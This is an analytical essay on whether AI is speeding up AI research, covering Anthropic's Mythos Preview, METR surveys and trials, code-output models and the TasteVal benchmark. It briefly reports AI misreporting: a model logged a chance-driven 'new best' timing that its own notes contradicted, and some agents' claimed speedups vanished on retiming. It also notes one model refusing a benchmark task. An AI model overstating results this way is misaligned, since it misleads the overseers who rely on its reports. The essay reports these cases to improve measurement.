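Anthropic also reported that, in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it was less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic looked at the full timeline.

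That is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it does little to explain why Mythos Preview scored so high. The stories are about what the model did once staff could use it, and most of the research behind it must have been done earlier. The follow-up was also one-sided, as Anthropic acknowledges, because checking claims that might be too large can't reveal contributions that staff overlooked.

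Todd considers four explanations. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging on the public index. Second, the company could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it can't keep repeating. Third, models could be learning general skills of planning and correcting their own errors. Fourth, AI could be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress is about three times as fast. Todd finds the first two most plausible. He doubts the fourth because the help researchers got from Opus 4.6 looks too small to cause such a jump, but he rules none of the four out.

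Under the third explanation, scores on long tasks could keep rising faster and faster without AI doing any research, because a model that can manage a task of several weeks may already have most of the skills it needs for one of several months. A commenter on Todd's essay was sceptical, since a junior developer who can deliver a major feature can't necessarily guide a huge project over several years. Still, continued acceleration would fit this explanation as well as it fits AI assistance, so waiting for more results may not settle the matter.

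Claude Opus 4.7 is a more useful comparison, because it came out nine days after Mythos Preview but scored on the old trend. Researchers at the same company presumably had much the same AI help with both models, so AI help doesn't easily explain why only one jumped, whereas a difference in model size would. The comparison is also a problem for Anthropic's own account, which credits human research, because a research advance should have improved Opus 4.7 too. Perhaps the advance came too late for Opus 4.7, or it helps only larger models.

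It is unclear how unusual the training run was. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train Mythos Preview. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, though it could still be a big step for Anthropic if its earlier models were below that trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's overall acceleration, so a bigger model may explain much of this one jump but not the faster pace.

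Tuning to benchmarks is unlikely to be the main cause. When Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models from the index, the bend remained, although its size varied considerably. On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is a larger model and some human advances of unknown value, with AI assistance making the work happen somewhat sooner. The interviews are much stronger evidence that AI did not originate the advances than that it made little difference.

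### The lag between an assistant and its effects

A model's score reflects the AI assistants its developers had while building it. Anthropic notes that if AI sped up the work on Mythos Preview, the speedup came from earlier models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself will show up only in its successors.

Suppose the invented company spends six months researching each model and then three months training and testing it, when it is too late to add new ideas. In month 0, its researchers get an assistant that lets them do 1.5 times as much research per month. The table shows how much research goes into models released at different times, measured in months of work at the old pace.

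| Release | Research months before the assistant | Research months with it | Total at the old pace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | none |
| Month 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 25% |
| Month 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 50% |

The assistant makes no difference to the model released in month 3 and has its full effect only in month 9. An analyst who checks in month 3 will wrongly conclude that the assistant is useless. One who puts the breakpoint at month 0 will group models that benefited with models that didn't, and will usually underestimate the change in slope.

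In practice, the lag between AI assistance and its effect on a new model varies, because a company can add some improvements late in training but has to fix the model's size and much of its data long before. Staff also start using a model before its public release, so the release date is only a rough guide to when the help began. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview, so much of the research behind Mythos Preview probably relied on Opus 4.5 and older models. Todd is therefore being generous to the AI explanation when he asks whether the uplift from Opus 4.6 could have caused the jump, and even that uplift could not have caused it.

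Because of the lag, we also can't use Opus 4.7's ordinary score to judge how useful Mythos Preview was to researchers. Nine days, or even a few extra weeks of internal use, was too short for Mythos Preview's help to show in that score.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and to organizational investment.

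As in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, a model is above the line and the company credits something other than AI. An outsider can't easily check either cause that Google DeepMind named. "Organizational investment" is particularly vague, since it might mean hiring, giving one project priority over others, or getting teams to share chips. The company could at least put a number on an increase in compute.

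The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop future versions of Gemini.

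Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a *Financial Times* article that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, reports an interview in which Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with both the recent leap in capabilities and the faster releases. But he also gave other explanations. He said the lab had worked out six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and that these had succeeded one after another. He named Google's control of its own chips, data centres and products as a further strength. He gave no figures for how much any of these factors mattered.

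Both accounts could be true. AI can be a major factor in progress without changing its pace if it only offsets the growing difficulty of the work. AI may also have sped up some stages while others limited overall progress, which would fit the words "end-to-end". The later statement also covers newer models, though two months is little time for a large change to take effect.

Faster releases are weak evidence of faster progress. Morris describes the four new Gemini models as tuned to different balances of speed and depth, and a company can release several such versions quickly without improving its best model any faster.

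The two statements also had different audiences. A safety report that found an acceleration would have raised awkward questions about risk. Kavukcuoglu was speaking a month after Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day because investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. The claim that AI spending speeds up further AI progress would have helped reassure them. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend. If the lab added the newer models to its index and published the compute behind each one, outsiders could check whether the trend had changed by November.

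### Tracing a single advance

Because an overall trend has too many causes to separate cleanly, investigators can instead reconstruct the history of a single advance. The records they need often exist already. For example, Anthropic automatically monitors transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, for misbehaviour. The same transcripts could show whether a person or a model first proposed an idea, who designed the decisive experiment and who noticed what the result meant.

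An investigator should trace the work from well before the AI session in which the advance seems to happen. Otherwise, a model that carries out a plan from last month's meeting will appear to have invented it. The investigator should also measure the result again. In a case from the Mythos Preview card, the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a faster timing by chance. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. Anyone who counted the new bests in that log would have credited the model with an improvement that was only noise.

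Logs of successes leave out most of the work. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The news site The Decoder describes how METR used it to estimate the effort that research takes. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4% per step. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or about 70 hours for an average step.

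The contributors had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. An assistant that helps people discard bad ideas quickly can bring an advance forward by weeks while contributing nothing to the idea that worked. That help would not show up in the list of records or in answers about who had the idea.

Authors' statements are most useful when they go against the authors' interests and outsiders can inspect the work. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discusses a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that solved a problem open for decades. The paper gives a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and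 clarify.

Researchers normally want credit for their ideas, so they are easy to believe when they credit AI instead. Anyone can read the proof, and the decades of failed attempts give some idea of how far people had got without AI. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, credited themselves for advances that the public can't examine, so their statement is weaker evidence, though they may well be right.

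A company can measure how much a new technique helps by training two small models, one with it and one without. This is routine, but the result may not hold for larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, for example, grows with model size. Measuring how much AI contributed to finding the technique requires repeating the research itself without AI, starting from what people knew beforehand. The original researchers can't do this because they already know the answer. A new team would need similar skill, months of time and a willingness to work without its usual tools. That willingness is a serious obstacle, since 30% to 50% of the software developers in METR's experiment said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

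Public contests make repetition easier, because each record leaves a complete starting point for the next attempt. METR had six AI models, working alone, continue the NanoGPT speedrun from record 78 with up to $10,000 to spend, and the models made only small contributions. To measure what AI adds to human work, an experimenter could start two groups of people from the same record and give AI to only one group.

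A company also has to decide which advances to trace, whichever method it uses. Anthropic traced the ones that staff had already credited to AI. Choosing advances at random from the list of changes that went into a new model would make overlooked contributions as likely to turn up as exaggerated ones.

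## Measuring how much faster researchers work

A company makes too many small improvements to trace each one to a person or a model. To estimate AI's total contribution, an analyst needs the researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI. An analyst can ask the researchers, run an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI, or count what researchers produce. For the models of late 2025 and early 2026, estimates from these methods ranged from barely above 1 to about 4. Some of that spread is error, but much of it exists because the methods measure different things.

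### Faster at which tasks?

Imagine a researcher who used to spend all 40 hours of her week on experiments. AI doesn't help her with those, but it lets her build web pages for displaying results 30 times as fast as she could by hand. She now spends 4 hours a week on such pages and 36 on experiments. There are three ways to say how much faster she works:

- On her old tasks, she is no faster. The answer is 1.
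- Her new week would take 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours without AI, so the answer is 156 / 40 = 3.9.
- If a week's web pages are as useful to her project as 8 hours of experiments, her week is now worth 36 + 8 = 44 of the old hours. The answer is 1.1.

Researcher uplift is the last of these, the gain in value. It should lie between the other two if she spends her time sensibly. She wouldn't give up 4 hours of experiments for pages worth less than that, so the uplift is at least 1. And if the pages had been worth 120 hours of experiments, she would have built them by hand before she had AI, so it is less than 3.9. (AI can also make valuable work possible that she couldn't have done at all, and then "time saved" means very little.)

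METR (2026) uses a similar web-page example to explain why people who think in terms of speed usually overstate their gain in value. Anthropic reported, for instance, that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Four years of work in a month is a 48-fold speed-up. But the fixes were presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, or it would already have assigned someone to make them.

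### What Anthropic's staff report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or about 2.5 times and twice their productivity without the model. With so few people, one high estimate can raise the mean substantially. If only one person gave the 700% estimate, leaving it out would lower the mean gain to about 115%.

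Anthropic's previous surveys focused on heavy users and got higher figures. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The system card does not give the wording of the productivity question. An older questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked staff to choose from ranges such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Staff had to decide for themselves whether an extra web page counted as getting more done.

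In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, using a larger sample and a better question than the previous survey. Respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have taken on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few huge answers, was also about 4, though Anthropic notes that the answers varied widely.

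The condition about projects should exclude work that people took up only because AI made it easy, but it doesn't exclude extra tasks within a project, such as a second analysis or a nicer dashboard. Anthropic suspects that the true figure for March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about these distinctions.

The median rose from 2 to 4 between the two surveys. The 2.5 figure is an arithmetic mean, so it shouldn't be compared with the 4, which is a median. Part of the increase may reflect who answered, because the March poll covered research teams while the February survey included maintenance staff.

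About the same share of respondents in each survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or might be able to within three months, even though the reported productivity gain had doubled. In the February survey, 2 of the 16 said that Opus 4.6 already could, and 3 more thought it likely within three months, given better tooling. When Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview, 1 said it already could and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months. Perhaps Mythos Preview made people faster at parts of the job without getting much closer to doing all of it, or perhaps the samples are too small to draw a conclusion from.

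By autumn the figure had tripled again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models gave an uplift of about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. She doesn't say what the staff were asked, how many answered, or how the answers were averaged.

| Models and date | Who answered | What they compared | Reported uplift |
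|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 technical staff in varied roles | Wording not published | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Output with the model and with no AI, on projects they would have had anyway | Median 4 |
| Internal models, autumn 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | About 12 |

An uplift of 12 would literally mean that researchers finish a year of their old work every month, including meetings and thinking. Cotra finds that the staff's figure agrees with her own rough estimate of 10, which she inferred from Anthropic's doubled pace of progress. But she calls her estimate very uncertain, and two imprecise estimates can agree by chance. A 12-fold speedup in producing code is much easier to believe. Better evidence may exist in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*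 (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

### METR's objections to the February survey

The survey of 16 people was also the main evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey could not support that conclusion. METR mostly criticised the question about replacing an entry-level researcher, but anyone who surveys staff about productivity could make the same mistakes.

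The lowest answer staff could give to that question was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The form's wording may also have influenced the answers. At the top, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards. It also put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could anchor people towards understating the model's capabilities.

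Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when talking to a colleague. Nobody followed up with the other eleven, some of whom might have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

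One of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no when it reported that 0 of 16 thought the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people answered no after follow-up and one did not answer.

METR agreed in the end that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. The survey's flaws mostly biased answers about the model's abilities downward, whereas people asked about their own productivity tend to overestimate it, so no single discount will correct both kinds of answer.

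### Asking about value

METR tried to write better questions for a survey of its own, which it ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about speed, and three approached value from different sides:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
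- how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answer was a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. We would expect such a gap if people are spending some of their time on extra tasks that take little effort. METR had expected a larger gap.

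The answers were less consistent than they should have been. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to these two questions. The answers also didn't clearly show that people would need more copies than months, which METR had expected because ten people can't coordinate as smoothly as one person working ten times as fast.

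METR read all seven responses in which at least two of the value answers were 10 or more. It could look at the public work of two of these respondents, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two more responses and had too little information about another two. The last respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample is tiny, but these cases are a good reason to ask for examples before believing a figure like 12.

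METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate AI's help, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. The sample as a whole is hardly representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who finish a long survey about AI may well have unusual views on it.

The change over time may be the most useful result for explaining a recent acceleration. Looking back, the median respondent estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, compared with 2 times for March 2026. Progress in early 2025 already benefited from the 1.3 times gain, so the additional gain was 2 / 1.3, or about 1.5 times. Anthropic's figure of 4 is relative to having no AI at all, so it overstates the change since 2025 even if every respondent was right.

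METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about other people's output, since they already have to judge whether AI tools are worth the money. It also proposes asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without AI for a month, then having some of them actually do it. In METR's own survey, where the question was hypothetical, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

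### Randomised trials

A randomised trial doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of how long work would have taken. METR's first one ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

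The slowdown result is out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. The mistaken belief is more interesting. People had just done the work, some of it with AI and some without, and still thought AI had sped them up. Taking 19% longer means working at about 0.84 times the normal speed, but they believed they had worked at 1.2 times, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. The same factor would bring Anthropic's reported 4 down to a little under 3. This is only a rough guide, because Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains the error, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience.

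METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The central estimates imply that the returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI, and the new ones about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

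METR warned readers not to trust these estimates. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed developers who refused to work without AI and tasks that other developers withheld. One developer admitted to avoiding the tasks that would have shown the largest gains, those that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 5 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 4.5 hours each and the other two take half an hour each.

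All ten tasks: 50 hours by hand, 8 × 4.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 37 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.35

Without the last two: 40 hours by hand, 8 × 4.5 = 36 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.11

The developer has hidden more than two-thirds of the gain by withholding two tasks. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people away.

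Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an agent and worked on something else while it ran, so they struggled to say how many hours the first task had taken. In the first trial, AI hadn't seemed to change which tasks developers did. By the second, some had switched to tasks that suit AI, so even an accurate measurement of hours might not have measured value.

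A trial can be redesigned, but each option has a drawback. An experimenter can assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that participants have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but then anyone who dreads weeks without AI won't sign up. The experimenter can instead choose the task and give everyone AI, as METR did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, but then the trial doesn't compare working with AI to working without it. A trial on open-source software also measures only coding, while AI researchers spend much of their time deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

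### Counting code

Companies already keep records of the code their staff produce, so it can be counted without recruiting volunteers or guessing what would have happened without AI. The most quoted figure is the eightfold rise that Anthropic reported in code merged (added to the company's shared codebase) per engineer. Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

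Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise, 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another, while Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Using 2024 alone or 2021 to 2024 makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat over those years. Including 2025 would matter, because output was already climbing by then. Anthropic also writes of the "typical" engineer, but Kwa points out that the figure is an average, calculated by dividing all the code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few people running many agents at once could account for much of the rise.

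Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the line count overstates the gain more for late 2025 than for mid-2026, so the real gain grew faster between those dates than the line count did.

Merged code also includes code for the company's products. A better app for Anthropic's customers may be very valuable, but it doesn't make the next model stronger. If AI has sped up product engineers much more than researchers, an average across the whole company will exaggerate the effect on research.

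### From code to researcher uplift

Researchers also have to read, think and talk to one another, so Kwa set out in July 2026 to work out what the rise in code implies for their work as a whole. He used a standard economic model, in which output depends on two inputs that can partly replace each other:

U = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

- U is the researcher uplift.
- b is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa uses 0.5.
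- g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding.
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. When s is close to 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When s is large, more of one easily makes up for less of the other.

The model assumes that AI speeds up coding and nothing else. (At s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as s approaches 1 it approaches the simpler U = g^b.)

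Anthropic hasn't published g. It has published the rise in code output, which Kwa calls M, and M is 8. The two differ because people change how they spend their time when coding gets faster. If code can replace other work, they will code for more of the day. If it can't, they will soon have all the code they can use and will spend more time on everything else. In the model, researchers choose whatever split produces the most research, which makes the share of time they spend coding

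c = b × g^(s−1) / [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]

Code output is speed multiplied by time, so it rises by

M = g × c / b

Putting the first equation into the second gives

M = g^s / [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)] = g^s / U^(s−1)

The last step works because the expression in square brackets also appears in the formula for U. Anyone who knows M and assumes values for b and s can solve for g, and then for U.

Take b = 0.5 and s = 2, so that code replaces other work fairly easily. Then

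8 = g² / (0.5g + 0.5), which rearranges to g² − 4g − 4 = 0

g = 2 + √8 ≈ 4.83

U = 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5 ≈ 2.91

c = 0.5 × 4.83 / 2.91 ≈ 0.83

In this case AI makes coding just under five times as fast. Researchers respond by spending 83% of their time coding instead of 50%, and the two changes together produce eight times as much code. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of s.

| Elasticity s | Coding speed-up g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
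|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Nobody knows s, but the uplift hardly depends on it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code, and that would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, much of the rise comes from people coding for more of the day, so AI needn't have sped them up as much. Kwa points out that this stability is partly a coincidence, because it is greatest when M is close to e² (about 7.4), and M here is 8.

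The table also helps rule out some values of s. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, or that they code 114 times as fast, so he takes s to be at least 0.5.

The uplift depends far more on b than on s. At s = 1, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 8^b, which is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, 2.8 if they spent half, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose b = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He says he is quite unsure of it and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

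### How much of the extra code counts

The model treats every line of code as equally useful, which is clearly too generous. AI probably helps more with routine code than with code where a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. In Kwa's second version of the model, the speed-up on important code is only the cube root of the speed-up on routine code, so if routine code becomes 27 times as fast to write, important code becomes 3 times as fast. With mixes of the two that he considers plausible, this version gives an uplift between about 2.3 and 2.7.

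AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. The range is wide because only ten developers had both tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 gives about 4.4, and the second model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

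Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that increase began, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones.

Other code works but barely matters, and Kwa thinks some of it may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. He argues that it can't be almost worthless, because people choose to spend time on it. If AI makes such code 25 times as fast to write and people still choose to write it, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much, line for line, as the important code they could have written by hand instead.

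That argument only works if people divide their time well, and Kwa admits that this is doubtful. Directing a team of agents can be more fun than thinking through a hard problem, so people may spend extra hours coding because they enjoy it. Someone using the model would take those hours as a sign that code had become more valuable.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with a central estimate of around 2.5. The true figure could be higher, because AI presumably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

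Nate Rush of METR, who commented on a draft, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one metric. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code has very little value, the eightfold rise in code is a rise of about 2.5 times in code that matters. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush is also unsure whose work the eightfold figure describes.

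None of his assumptions is far-fetched, and his result is close to the 1.55 that the Redwood Research essay on Mythos Preview gave as a low-confidence guess. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, any estimate from about 1.5 to 3 is defensible. The staff's median of 4 looks too high, given what METR has found about self-reports. Nobody has published enough about the 12 to say how far off it might be.

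Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing research secrets. It could publish how its researchers divided their time before they had coding agents and how they divide it now, which would help settle both b and s. It could also separate research code from product code, and estimate wordiness by having a model delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

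## Testing AI on research tasks

Surveys and code counts give a rough idea of how much more researchers get done with AI, but they can't show which parts of research AI could do by itself. To find out, evaluators give AI and people the same task and the same budget of time, money or computing power, then score what each has produced when the budget runs out. Without the human score as a baseline, a high AI score might only mean that the task was easy.

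RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research problems, is an early example of this design. METR (2026) pointed out in July that AI agents beat people on RE-Bench with small budgets but lost to them with large ones. One possible reason is that agents quickly find all the improvements they can and then get stuck, while people keep finding others. If so, running an agent for twice as long wouldn't double the gain.

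METR therefore proposes reporting the budget at which people catch up, which it calls the expenditure horizon. For the NanoGPT speedrun, it estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. Measured against that rate, the agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. For the best of them, a test with a $1,000 budget would show AI ahead, and a test with a $10,000 budget would show it behind. (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the one they had started from.)

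### Separating judgment from coding

In tests like RE-Bench, agents write their own code, so a good score can come from good ideas or from fast, accurate programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a test that separates the two. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once someone else has chosen the problem.

TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. That task provides about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin to 12 million of Zulu. The participant chooses 500 million tokens for training a small model. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text,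 with every language counting equally. To score well, the participant has to decide what counts as junk and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

The participant describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The coding agent is Claude Opus 4.8 for every participant, human or AI, so a difference in scores should reflect the choice of experiments. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. Participants can check their progress on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that they never see.

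Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field first, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The study then ran 20 models, usually six times on each task, and compared them with the experts by their use of computing power:

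compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would match the best human attempt after about 17 hours of computing (40 / 2.3). Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven hardly changes the result.

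The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. But their scores at the end of the 40 hours, relative to the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible if progress on a task slows as the budget runs out. A model can reach the expert's score in half the time and then gain little from the remaining hours.

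The scoring rule also makes leads look larger. It counts the weaker side as having needed its whole budget, so an expert who got her best score after 25 hours and didn't improve on it in the next 15 counts as having needed 40. She did spend those hours, so the rule is defensible, but a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 makes 2.3 times as much progress.

### Does AI supply judgment or only labour?

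TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can be good at some of the decisions about what to try in research. People are often credited with the research even when AI writes nearly all the code, on the grounds that they make these decisions. Choosing experiments better also helps a company get more out of the chips it has, whereas faster programmers soon leave it short of chips to test their ideas on. On tasks like TasteVal's, a multiplier of 2.3 would have the same benefit as running every experiment on a chip 2.3 times as fast.

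On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.14, so it needed about seven times as much computing as the best expert. Anthropic would have wasted a lot of computing power by letting that model direct its research. This makes it easier to believe the company's account that people came up with the advances behind Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The same claim about a model from late 2026 would need new evidence.

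The tasks are easier to learn from than most research at an AI company, because scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to see how much this quick feedback helped. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, since the experts had seen their scores.

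Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This weakness could do more harm in a large company than it did in TasteVal, because a team there can spend weeks on the wrong approach after one misleading result.

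Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this result doesn't show that AI is less original than human researchers. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe, and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing something to be worthwhile.

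It is harder to test whether AI can judge which research is worth doing, because researchers themselves disagree about this. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers, and estimates that human researchers agree with those answers only 77% of the time. The limited evidence suggests that AI is worse at this than at designing experiments.

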